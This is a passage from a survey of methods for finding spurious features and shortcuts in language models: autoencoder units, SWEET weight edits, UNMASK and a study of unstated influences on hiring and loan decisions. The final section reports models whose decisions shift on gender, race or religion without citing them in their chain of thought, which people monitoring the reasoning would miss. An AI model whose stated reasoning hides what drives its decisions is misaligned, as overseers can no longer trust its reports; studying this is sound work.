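Later researchers have automated more of the procedure. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeats the experiment with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts and replaces the human judge with an automatic ranking. But the ranking measures how much each unit contributes to accuracy in predicting gender on the balanced set, so it needs the labelled data that SHIFT was meant to avoid. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) search for units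 by fitting a linear regression that predicts the label from the units' activations, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. They report accuracy comparable to SHIFT's with much less computation. The regression uses only observed activations, so a large weight shows that a unit is associated with the label, but is weaker evidence that the model relies on the unit than switching it off would provide.

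### Recovering planted correlations

Units can also help people search a collection of texts for correlations, whichever model will later be trained on the texts. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) passed documents through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose autoencoder has 65,536 units, about 61,500 of which already had descriptions. They recorded which units were active anywhere in each document, in effect tagging it with thousands of properties.

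They then looked for pairs of units that were active in the same documents more often than chance, using a version of PMI scaled to run from −1 to 1. Most such pairs are obvious, like "dog" and "pet", so they kept only high-scoring pairs whose descriptions had little in common.

The researchers tested the method by planting correlations in a collection of general text. One set of planted texts paired Croatian with emojis, another paired explanations of the rules of baseball with slang, and a third paired economics with both conservative opinions and an academic tone. The method recovered the correlations with only 10 planted texts among 990 others. A language model that read the same 1,000 texts and listed up to ten correlations found the planted ones only some of the time, and its success varied when the researchers shuffled the texts.

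When the test was repeated with 10,000 texts, the unit pairs again included the planted correlations. The language model had to read the texts in ten batches of 1,000, and the table gives the number of batches in which it found each correlation.

| Planted correlation | 20 planted texts | 50 planted texts | 100 planted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
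| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative slant | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The comparison somewhat favors the units. Jiang and colleagues counted a pair as a success if its descriptions contained certain keywords, which for Croatian included "russian" and "slavic". Only some of the listed pairs were relevant, so a person would still have to pick them out. Most of the experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, which newer models have long since surpassed.

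On 5,000 comments from CivilComments, the method found that units for offensive language occurred together with units for race, gender and religion. Ranking single words by their PMI with the toxicity label had produced only insults. The units revealed these associations because the method compares every property with every other and does not need a label.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a model had learned a correlation they found in its training data. In 10,000 examples used to train the assistant Tulu-3, units for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to occur with a unit for "hope" in the replies. The researchers read the examples and found that many replies to maths problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct", because the model that wrote them had received a formatting instruction to include it. They then wrote new prompts that varied in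 topic and format. Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character, sometimes even for programming questions. An ordinary Llama model of the same size never used it.

To guard against bad descriptions, they had a language model write new ones for the 200 most important units before comparing the outputs of different models. They also warned the model summarising the results that some descriptions would be inaccurate. Some pairs that seemed surprising turned out to be two badly described units that responded to the same thing.

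### When the description is wrong

A unit can have a convincing description and still respond to something else. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined units that seem to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find these by comparing texts in which a model reasons step by step with ordinary text, and choosing the units whose activity differs most. But the reasoning texts also contain many more words like "wait" and "let", so this method would easily select a unit that only detects "wait".

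Ma and colleagues required a genuine reasoning unit to meet three conditions. It must be much more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on other text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic. They selected the top 100 units for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

The first test inserted a few of the words most strongly associated with each unit into 64-token passages of ordinary text. Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of the units became significantly more active, though this includes small effects. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the units showed large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

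The second test covered 248 of the surviving units. For each one, the language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what pattern the unit detected and tried to write counterexamples. A text without reasoning that contained the pattern counted if it pushed the unit above half of its highest activation on real reasoning. A paraphrase of a reasoning text counted if the unit stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and usually needed one or two. None of the 248 units qualified as genuine, and Gemini classified 236 as false positives with high confidence.

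Unit 163 in one layer of Gemma-3-4B is typical. It was active on a passage in which a model planned how to explain image captioning. It was also strongly active on directions for tourists visiting temple ruins, who first need to cross the jungle and must then wear suitable clothing. It was not active on a paraphrase of the captioning passage that left out phrases like "I needed to". The unit seems to detect a sentence pattern in which a purpose is followed by words like "first" and "then" and verbs like "need" and "must".

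Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why autoencoders favour such cues. Suppose that reasoning appears in the activations as a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", along one direction, plus a second part that varies with the content and spreads over many directions. In their simplified model, the penalty on active units reduces every number by a fixed amount and sets anything smaller than that amount to zero. In an invented example, the cue and the second part both have size 1, but the second part is spread over 400 directions, so it is typically about 0.05 along each. If the penalty subtracts 0.1, the cue survives at 0.9, but only about 1% of the second part (measured by its squared size) survives, so the autoencoder loses most of the reasoning.

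The result of zero out of 248 partly reflects how strict the test was. A capable model with ten attempts could probably find a few counterexamples to most short descriptions, including many useful ones. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning may be spread across many units, or that a unit may combine a cue with some real reasoning. Reasoning is also much more abstract than the properties in SHIFT. A unit that detects only the word "she" represents gender poorly, but it is still the right unit to remove from a profession classifier.

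Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAEVerbalizer* that descriptions based on a unit's observed behaviour tend to be superficial. They trained a language model to describe a unit from its direction alone, which may produce better descriptions. The model could also describe units it had not seen in training. Its descriptions would still need testing against counterexamples, since a fluent description can be wrong.

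### Editing weights to reduce the effect of distractors

Researchers can remove a spurious influence from a model without a reliable description of it. *SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reason at length about maths problems and make mistakes when the problem includes an irrelevant condition. Its method starts from at most 20 counterfactual pairs, each consisting of a problem the model solved and the same problem with an added distractor, which the model failed. From these pairs it computes two directions in the model's activations, without using an autoencoder.

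To find the first direction, Fu and colleagues ran the model over the same written solution twice, once after the original problem and once after the altered one. They found the points where the model's next-token predictions differed most and averaged the differences in activations there. Since the solution text is identical, the differences must come from the distractor. To find the second direction, they had the model write its own solution to each version and compared the average activations over the two solutions.

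They then identified the neurons and attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) that push the activations along these directions. With d as a direction of length 1 and W as a component's output weights, the edit is

W′ = (I − d dᵀ) W

This removes the part of the component's output that lies along d and leaves the rest unchanged. They edited the top 25% of the neurons that contribute to the first direction and all the attention heads that contribute to the second. The edit requires no further training and works on new problems without any change to the prompt.

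The table shows the average accuracy of five models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on five maths benchmarks. The relative gap is the accuracy lost to distractors as a share of accuracy on the original problems. SEAL is an existing method for reducing unnecessary reasoning.

| | Original problems (%) | With distractors (%) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 65.2 | 53.7 | 17.6 |
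| SEAL | 67.8 | 62.7 | 7.6 |
| SWEET | 67.2 | 65.5 | 2.5 |

Editing the weights raised accuracy on problems with distractors by 11.8 points and did not reduce average accuracy on ordinary problems. Accuracy fell in some individual cases. For example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from 73.5% to 71.3% on the original problems of one benchmark.

Fu and colleagues link the first direction to "over-integration", in which the model works the irrelevant condition into its solution, and the second to "overthinking", in which it keeps doubting and revising steps that were already fine. The evidence for the first link is good. The words most closely associated with the first direction include "also", "given" and "additionally", and removing that direction reduced the share of solutions that repeated the distractor's wording by 77.5%, compared with only 0.6% for the second.

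The second direction is harder to interpret because the words associated with it, which include "OCR", "Berg" and "Devin", suggest no clear meaning. Fu and colleagues therefore studied its effects, and found that removing it made solutions shorter even when there was no distractor. SEAL alone achieved 9.0 of the 11.8 points, which suggests that overthinking was a large part of the problem. But other methods shortened solutions more than SWEET did without matching its accuracy with distractors, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

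SWEET needs pairs of inputs that differ in a suspected feature, so it cannot discover distractors that nobody has thought of. Fu and colleagues tested only one kind of distractor, irrelevant conditions in maths problems, and had a language model write them.

### From a description to an ignore instruction

SHIFT and SWEET act directly on a model's internals, whereas an ignore instruction gives the model only a description of the feature. If the description is wrong, the model is told to ignore the wrong thing. Suppose a detector reports that an essay-grading model relies on a unit like number 163, described as "step-by-step reasoning". The unit actually responds to phrases like "first" and "need to", which would be sensible to ignore. But an instruction based on the description would tell the model to ignore step-by-step reasoning, which a grader should reward.

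Before using the description, a tester should therefore look for texts that fit it but leave the unit inactive, and for texts that activate the unit without fitting it. Ma and colleagues' test includes both checks. If the description fails, the tester can often use the counterexamples to write a better one, as happened with unit 163.

Even if the description of a unit is accurate, the instruction can help only if the model that receives it relies on the property described. Switching off a unit shows whether it matters inside the model that contains it, but in Jiang and colleagues' method the units belong to the reader model, which may not be the model to be repaired. The safest test is to edit the input into a counterfactual pair, here the same essay with and without the phrases.

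People still have to decide whether the task needs the property and how broadly to word the instruction. Listing all 55 units that SHIFT removed would be impractical in a prompt, so the natural summary is "ignore gender", which covers more than any one of them. The broader wording might also cover signs of gender that the autoencoder failed to capture, but it could lead the model to discount relevant facts, such as a professor's research on women's health. Setting units to zero has a fixed effect on the activations, whereas the effect of an instruction depends on how the model interprets it. So the tester needs to run the edited inputs again with the instruction in the prompt, along with some inputs where the right answer depends on related facts that the model should still use.

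## Generating and testing candidate shortcuts with UNMASK

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, represents each candidate feature as a line of code that returns true or false for any input, instead of as a loose description. Software can then count how often the feature occurs, check whether an edit has removed it, and group training examples by it, without a person labelling anything. A language model proposes the features, statistical tests discard those with no link to a label, and edited inputs show which of the rest a trained model relies on. UNMASK then uses the surviving features to repair the model.

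Ravuru and Srivastava tested UNMASK mainly on BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI. One feature it found was the presence of negation words in the hypothesis. People had already found by counting words that this feature is associated with contradiction, so it is a good example to follow through the whole procedure.

### Proposing features as code

Ravuru and Srivastava took 5,000 examples from MNLI's training data, balanced across the three labels, and gave them to GPT-4o in batches of 40 without the labels. For each batch, GPT-4o could propose up to five patterns that recurred in the examples but were not logically necessary for the task, each with a description and a line of Python. The 125 batches produced 625 candidates.

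To detect negation, the code splits the hypothesis at spaces and checks whether any piece is on a list of 21 words, including "never", "no", "not", "nothing" and contractions such as "don't". This check is exact but literal, so it misses "No" at the start of a sentence, "nothing" before a full stop, and words that aren't on the list, such as "nobody" and "cannot". Asking a language model whether a feature is present would be more flexible but less reliable. On ten trial features, Qwen3-32B's answers agreed with code 93.9% of the time overall, but only 84.8% of the time when a feature combined or negated simpler conditions.

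Merging candidates with nearly identical descriptions reduced the 625 to 395. Qwen3-32B then compared each description with what the code returned on the original examples, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty code, which left 301 working candidates. A final round merged features that had similar descriptions and were true of mostly the same examples, leaving 172.

### Testing the association with a label

Ravuru and Srivastava used 70% of the examples to look for associations and held back 30% to check them. For the negation words, their published figures imply roughly this table for the 1,500 held-back examples:

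| | Contradiction | Other labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a listed word | 158 | 139 | 297 |
| Without one | 342 | 861 | 1,203 |

The odds ratio is (158/139)/(342/861), or 2.86, and the predictivity is 0.53. Ravuru and Srivastava's introduction gives 2.86 as the figure for "never" alone, but their detailed results show that it is for the whole list. The four negation words usually used to group MNLI examples have a much higher odds ratio, about 7.4 by the group sizes given earlier, but they occur in only 16% of contradictions, compared with 32% for UNMASK's list. UNMASK's list is broader, mostly because it includes "not" and the contractions, so it is a weaker sign of the label.

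Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a table arising by chance. It keeps the row and column totals fixed and supposes that the words have nothing to do with the label. The probability that exactly *a* of the 297 examples with a listed word are contradictions is then

P(a) = C(500, a) · C(1000, 297 − a) / C(1500, 297)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. About 99 contradictions would be expected. The p-value is the total probability of all the tables that are no more likely than the observed one, and for 158 contradictions it is far below 0.001.

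With 172 features and three labels there are 516 such tests, so about 26 would have p-values below 0.05 even if no feature mattered. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a multiple-testing correction that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

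p(k) ≤ (k/516) × 0.05

It then accepts the k results with the smallest p-values. The result ranked first needs a p-value below about 0.0001 to pass on its own, but the 40th needs one below only about 0.004. This is less strict than applying the first threshold to every result, and it suits a search whose findings will be tested again.

A feature also needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and had to pass again on the held-back examples. Ravuru and Srivastava ranked the remaining features by log odds ratio, predictivity and coverage (the share of the label's examples that have the feature), weighted equally. They then removed overlapping features and kept the top ten, in which negation words ranked eighth.

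The top-ranked feature was "always", "all" or "every" in the premise together with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. Its odds ratio was 10.01, but its coverage was only 1%. These figures imply that about six held-back examples had the feature, five of them contradictions. Fisher's test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.018, the same as the published value, so the second check seems not to have corrected for the number of features. With so few examples, a high odds ratio for a rare feature is weak evidence, even after two rounds of testing.

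### Editing the words out

The next stage is a quick screen for whether the model relies on the cue. It uses examples where the cue is present but the true label contradicts it, such as neutral pairs with "never" in the hypothesis. If the model answers "contradiction" significantly more often on these than on examples without the cue, the feature passes. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* reports that standard models tend to do worst on neutral examples with negation, and Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT got only 62% of them right. All ten features passed the screen on both models, including some that later failed, so in this case the screen did not narrow the search.

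The stronger test compares counterfactual pairs. GPT-4o edits an example to remove the cue while keeping the true label. The code checks that the cue has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited example without being told the original label. If the labels differ, or the cue remains, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. For each accepted pair, the shift is

Δp = p(contradiction | edited) − p(contradiction | original)

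A feature counts as verified if the average shift is below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value under 0.01.

Across the 421 pairs for negation words, BERT's probability of "contradiction" fell by 7.9 points on average, although every edited example was still supposed to be a contradiction. Both models passed the test. The shifts had a standard deviation of nearly 30 points, with some pairs moving a lot and many hardly moving.

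One published edit removes the listed words but leaves the hypothesis negated. The original hypothesis denies that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, the temples "cannot" take this form because the style "is unknown". The result is therefore evidence that BERT relies on particular words, but weaker evidence that it relies on negation in general. The edit also removed "all" from the premise twice and eliminated three other features on the list. Ravuru and Srivastava remove all the detected features together by default, so the shift for each one is an upper limit on its own contribution.

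Mistakes in the edits could also explain some of the shift. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the right label (45 of 50 for MNLI and 49 of 50 for online comments). The MNLI failures were borderline cases in which the edit softened the claim, such as by changing "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a model correctly lowered its probability for contradiction by 80 points each time, the average shift would be −8 points even if the model didn't rely on the cue at all. The actual failures were milder than that, but they could still account for part of the effect.

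Rewording itself may also affect the results, because the original sentences come from the models' training data and the models may be unusually confident about them. A useful control would reword an example just as heavily but keep the cue. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which tests whether models of human preferences are biased by features such as length and vagueness, uses replies that GPT-4o has rewritten and then rewritten again. Comparing the two rewritten versions would help to separate the effect of a feature from the effect of rewriting.

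### Which features the models used

By this test, BERT relied on nine of the ten features and RoBERTa on six. Each model relied on the same features in all three training runs. The table shows BERT's shifts for six of the ten features.

| Feature | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Shift (points) | Verified on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared by the sentences | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
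| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| An absolute word in each sentence, only one of them negative | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
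| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The differences between the models are some of the best evidence that the test measures reliance. Both models received the same edits. If the edits for the fourth feature had often changed the true label, the predictions of RoBERTa, the more accurate model, should have shifted too, but their average shift was close to zero.

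Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a high odds ratio does not guarantee that a model uses a feature. That is true, but this feature is a poor example. BERT's shift was almost as large as for negation words in general, and it failed the test mainly because there were only 27 pairs. They calculate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Every hypothesis with this feature also contains a word from the general negation list, and BERT does rely on those words. It is still unclear whether BERT uses the rarer pattern.

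UNMASK verified none of its candidate shortcuts for sentiment classification. It found ten features, such as the presence of "superb" or "excellent", in each of two sets of film reviews, with average odds ratios of about 5. Only thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and removing them shifted BERT's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this because such words express sentiment, which is what the task measures.

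The result shows that BERT can classify a review as positive without those particular words, as one would hope. It may still use the word "excellent" when it is present, since the edits had to keep the review positive and so had to keep or add other praise. The result also suggests that rewording alone doesn't always cause a large shift, although a small edit may matter less in a long film review than in a single sentence.

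### Why a classifier prefers one feature to another

UNMASK can show that BERT uses negation words, but not why it learned to use them when the meaning of the sentences was also available. A set of experiments on "feature strength" addresses this question by training a classifier on data where either of two features predicts the label. For example, if all the code in a training set is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, the classifier can get every example right by detecting either the language or the presence of code. Its predictions on Spanish prose and English code then show which feature it learned, and in this case it was the language.

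The researchers repeated the contest for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, mostly by fine-tuning (further training) a small language model called Qwen3-1.7B. They found that they could give each feature a single strength score, much like a chess rating. If s is the strength and A and B are the two features, the classifier's preference for A over B is approximately

preference(A over B) = s(A) − s(B)

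Scores fitted without a given pair predicted that pair's winner 92.4% of the time. The strongest features were obvious throughout a passage, such as its language or letters replaced by digits. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. When the researchers made every sentence of a passage an outrageous lie, classifiers could still ignore the lies and sort the passages by emotional tone.

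These contests fit the earlier distinction between a feature's predictivity and its availability. In the training data both features predict the label perfectly, so predictivity cannot explain which one the model uses. In MNLI, by contrast, negation words have a predictivity of only 0.53, while the meaning of the sentences determines the label. But a model can detect "never" from one word, whereas it has to compare two whole sentences to recognise a contradiction. BERT plausibly learns the word first and then relies on it where the comparison is hard.

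A feature's strength can change, however. For a few pairs, a different feature was stronger when the researchers reversed which feature values went together. Adding counterexamples also weakened the stronger feature, and the effect depended on their number rather than their share of the data. Strength scores were similar but not identical across models, which is consistent with differences like those between BERT and RoBERTa.

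When the training prompt named the weaker feature as the one to use, fine-tuned classifiers usually moved towards it, but simple classifiers trained on the model's activations barely moved. This evidence is provisional because AI agents did most of the work, and the researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one of their many conclusions was wrong.

### Comparing automatic groups with manual labels

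The most direct comparison between UNMASK and manual labelling uses CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments. Six of the ten selected features were lists of identity terms, which together covered six of the eight identities that people had labelled in the data: Christian, Muslim, other religions, black, white and LGBTQ. UNMASK missed male and female. It also found three features that have no counterpart in the human labels: insults, interjections and frequent use of "you".

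All ten features passed the test on both models, with shifts of up to 67 points for the insults. The insults are hardly a spurious feature, though, because calling someone an "idiot" is a good reason to classify a comment as toxic. The default edits also remove several features together, so some of the 43- to 52-point shifts for identity terms may come from insults in the same comments. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore ran a stricter test that removed one feature and kept the others. On BERT, nine features passed this test and only the interjections failed.

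They then used the nine features to repair BERT with deep feature reweighting (DFR), a method from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). DFR retrains only a model's last layer, which combines the model's internal features into an answer. The retraining data contain equal numbers of examples from every group, so a comment that mentions Muslims, for example, is equally likely to be toxic or harmless. Balancing the data is safer than deleting the examples that support a shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign of the other labels.

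DFR works because a model often learns the core feature even when it relies on a spurious one. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training BERT on CivilComments after removing non-toxic comments that mention an identity and toxic comments that don't. The model's worst-group accuracy was 8.4%, but retraining its last layer on balanced data raised it to 66.5%.

Like Kirichenko and colleagues, UNMASK measured worst-group accuracy over 16 groups, one for each combination of label and identity. UNMASK formed the groups with code, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues used human identity labels.

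| Groups used to retrain BERT | Worst group before (%) | Worst group after (%) | Average accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, held-out data | 55.6 | 70.1 | 87.2 |
| Human labels, training data | 55.6 | 58.0 | 92.0 |
| UNMASK's code, training data | 58.97 | 71.84 | 90.99 |

Ravuru and Srivastava describe 71.84% as matching the 70.1% for human labels, but they took the second figure from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the method. Their BERT model also started from a higher accuracy, so UNMASK's gain was 12.9 points, compared with 14.5 for human labels. But UNMASK's groups came from the training data, where human labels had helped far less, and using them lowered average accuracy less. The two teams also trained the last layer differently. The figures support the claim that automatic groups can be about as useful as manual ones, but cannot show which are better.

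The comparison with simpler ways of finding features is fairer, because Ravuru and Srivastava ran those themselves with the same repair. Using the ten words most associated with toxicity gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%. Word associations that also passed UNMASK's statistical tests gave 68.2%, and GPT-4o's suggestions without those tests gave 65.1%. So both the language model's richer suggestions and the statistical tests seem to have helped.

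The order changed with another repair method, product of experts. This method trains a small model on the spurious features alone and combines its predictions with the main model's during training, so that the main model gains little from learning the same shortcuts. UNMASK's worst-group accuracy was 65.96%, compared with 69.34% for the simple word associations. For all eight identities, UNMASK's version wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones. Average accuracy over the 16 groups differed by less than a percentage point, so the choice of features mainly changed the balance between these two kinds of mistake.

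On MNLI, a version of product of experts did best, raising BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test of word-overlap shortcuts, from 52.4% to 65.0%. It lowered ordinary accuracy by at most slightly more than a point. Results varied a lot between training runs. The standard version reached 63.8%, but the same repair using simple word associations reached 60.5% in a single run, even though single words cannot express overlap between sentences. Most of the improvement on HANS may therefore not have depended on discovering the overlap feature.

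DFR, the best method for comments, made BERT less sensitive to the shortcut on MNLI but did not improve its answers. It reduced the shifts BERT showed on edited examples by 62%, but accuracy on the worst group (neutral pairs with negation) fell from 62% to 38%.

### Patterns in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages on data from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, which score an assistant's replies during its training. The benchmark checks whether a reward model gives the better reply the higher score. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model relies on the candidate shortcuts, so the results describe only the benchmark's replies.

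In the benchmark's "Focus" section, replies of more than 300 words were usually the worse ones, with an odds ratio of 6.39 and a predictivity of 0.82. That predictivity is only a little above the base rate. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), nearly every prompt in the benchmark comes with one good reply and three bad ones, so a reply chosen at random has about a 75% chance of being bad.

Ravuru and Srivastava say that such patterns recover known biases of reward models. But people often worry that reward models favour long replies, and in this part of the benchmark the long replies are usually bad. A reward model with that bias would do poorly on these examples, and we can't tell from the benchmark's counts whether a particular model has it. The strongest association, with an odds ratio of 161, was between good replies and refusals of requests for personal information. Refusing is the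 right answer to many such requests, so this feature may not be spurious either.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) includes the step missing here. It starts from 50 pairs of replies scored by a real reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and proposes explanations for the scores. It then filters these explanations using edited replies, which left six candidate biases. Finally, the method adds a suspected bias to the worse reply in a pair, without improving its substance, and trains the reward model to keep preferring the better reply.

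UNMASK could find only features that fit in a line of code, even when it had a reward model to test. Such features include length, headings and bullet points, but not a flattering tone or a slanted choice of topic. In the part of the benchmark that tests precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidates passed the statistical tests. That part may have no shortcuts, or it may have some that a line of code cannot express.

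## Discovering unstated influences on hiring, loan and admissions decisions

UNMASK needs labelled examples and a model's probability for each label. A company that screens job applicants with a commercial language model may have only the applications and the model's replies. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated procedure that works with just these. It searches for features that shift a model's decisions but do not appear as reasons in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. People who monitor a model by reading its reasoning would miss these influences.

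Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on three tasks, each with a yes-or-no decision. In the hiring task, the model read one of 1,336 résumés and decided whether to interview the candidate for a software engineering job. The other two tasks used 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. They call any systematic shift in decisions a "bias", whether or not it is unfair.

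### From 30 applications to thousands of pairs

For each task, software sorted the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and picked three from each. OpenAI's o3 read these 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposed "concepts" that might sway a biased reader. For each concept, o3 also wrote one instruction for adding the concept to an application, one for removing it, and a guide for checking whether a model's reasoning mentions it.

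A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, followed these instructions to turn each application into a counterfactual pair. For gender, it changed "Neil" to "Neila" or "He/him" to "She/her" and left the rest of the résumé alone. GPT-5.2 then rated up to 100 pairs per concept on whether the two versions differed only in that concept. A concept was kept if at least 75% of its pairs scored 4 or 5 out of 5. This check removed 235 of 556 concepts, or 42%.

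Next, GPT-5-mini read the tested model's reasoning on the original applications. The procedure dropped any concept that the tested model cited as a reason in more than 30% of its replies. It later applied the same limit to the pairs where the decision flipped. Repeating a fact from the application did not count as citing it as a reason.

### Testing which way decisions flip

Each pair gives two decisions. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the concept, and c the number in which it accepts only the version without it. If the concept has no effect, flips in the two directions should be about equally common. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from this:

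z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

With n pairs, the effect size is (b − c)/n, the difference between the two acceptance rates. The flip rate is (b + c)/n, which can be large even when the effect is zero.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows why the direction of the flips matters. On 919 medical questions, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The flip rate alone would suggest gender bias, when the model may only be sensitive to wording. McNemar's test avoids this mistake if rewording causes flips equally in both directions, but not if one version of each pair is consistently more persuasive.

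In one loan example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other despite the same debts. Neither reply mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 approvals. The published p-value of 9.15 × 10⁻⁷ (z ≈ 4.9) implies that changing the religion changed the decision for roughly 355 applications, about 224 in favour of the minority religion and 131 in favour of the majority one.

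The Bonferroni correction, which is stricter than the one in UNMASK, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of concepts tested. For Claude's loan decisions, 84 concepts reached this stage, so the threshold was 0.05/84, or about 0.0006. This keeps the chance of any false positives among the 84 below 5%. Arcuschin and colleagues applied the correction separately to each of the 21 combinations of model and task, so one would expect at most about one false positive among the 52 reported results.

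To save money, they tested 200 pairs first and roughly doubled the number at each stage. Checking repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to produce a significant result, so they used O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, which are very strict at first. If t is the share of the available applications used so far, the required z is

z(t) = z(final) / √t

For Claude's loan decisions, z(final) is about 3.4. After 200 of the 2,500 applications, z must exceed 12, which would take nearly 150 flips all in the same direction, but after 1,490 applications the threshold is 4.4. The procedure also abandoned a concept if, after at least 25 flips, its simulated chance of becoming significant was below 1%. Early stopping saved about a third of the cost, which came to $5,043, or $97 per result.

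The religion result is marked as stopped early, so the figure of 2,500 applications is probably too high. If the number was 1,490, as in another of Claude's loan results, the net difference would be 55 approvals from about 126 flips. Either way, more than a quarter of the flips went against the overall pattern. The models' replies also involved some random sampling, and each version got only one reply, so a single striking pair is weak evidence and the case for a bias depends on the totals.

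### Gender, race and language

The table shows how many of the seven models had each unstated influence and how much it changed their acceptance rates. Some models had several results for one influence because o3 proposed several versions of the same concept.

| Feature favoured | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 points | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 points | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 points |
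| Minority race or ethnicity | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 points | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 points | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 points |
| Minority religion | None | 1 model, 3.7 points | None |
| Spanish ability | 1 model, 4.0 points | None | None |
| English proficiency | None | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 points | None |
| Formal tone | None | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 points | None |

The largest effect on loan decisions was Claude's preference for minority applicants. In one pair of applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application called him Caucasian, Claude found the income implausible for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud. When it called him African American, Claude described the same figure as a "strong income level" and approved the loan.

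Karvonen and Marks had already found gender and race effects on the same résumés by testing features they chose themselves. The automated search found these effects again, but o3 had been prompted to pay special attention to factors that should not matter, such as protected attributes. The three language features are better evidence that the search can find features people don't usually test.

The gender results include a control. The feature to add was "female" in some concepts and "male" in others. GPT-4.1's interview rate rose by 2.9 points when "female" was added and fell by 2.8 to 3.0 points when "male" was added. If the effect came only from GPT-4.1-mini writing one version as the "positive" one, the rate would have risen in both cases.

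The language features have no such control, and their published pairs differ in more than language. In the formal version of one loan application, the applicant has been "diligently managing" his finances and wants a holiday with his family. In the casual version, he has been "pretty good" with money and wants to relax and have a great time. The formal applicant makes a stronger claim about his finances and mentions a family, and either difference could influence a lender.

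The Spanish example adds experience of translating documents as well as fluency. QwQ-32B's output lists "bilingualism" among the candidate's strengths, so this pair belongs to the 11.8% of flips in which the output cited the feature. To see whether any second language would help, Arcuschin and colleagues tested four languages on four other models, with 200 pairs each. Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while the effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to 2.0 points. Mandarin had a large effect on only one model. The differences between languages suggest that ethnic associations play a part, but no result was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

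All the gender effects favoured women, and all the effects of race and ethnicity favoured minority groups. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but did not test this. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) gives the idea some support. It reports that models favour female and Black candidates in hiring, but only weakly before alignment training, which is meant to make models helpful and safe. But the same models penalise disabled candidates, so the training does not favour every disadvantaged group.

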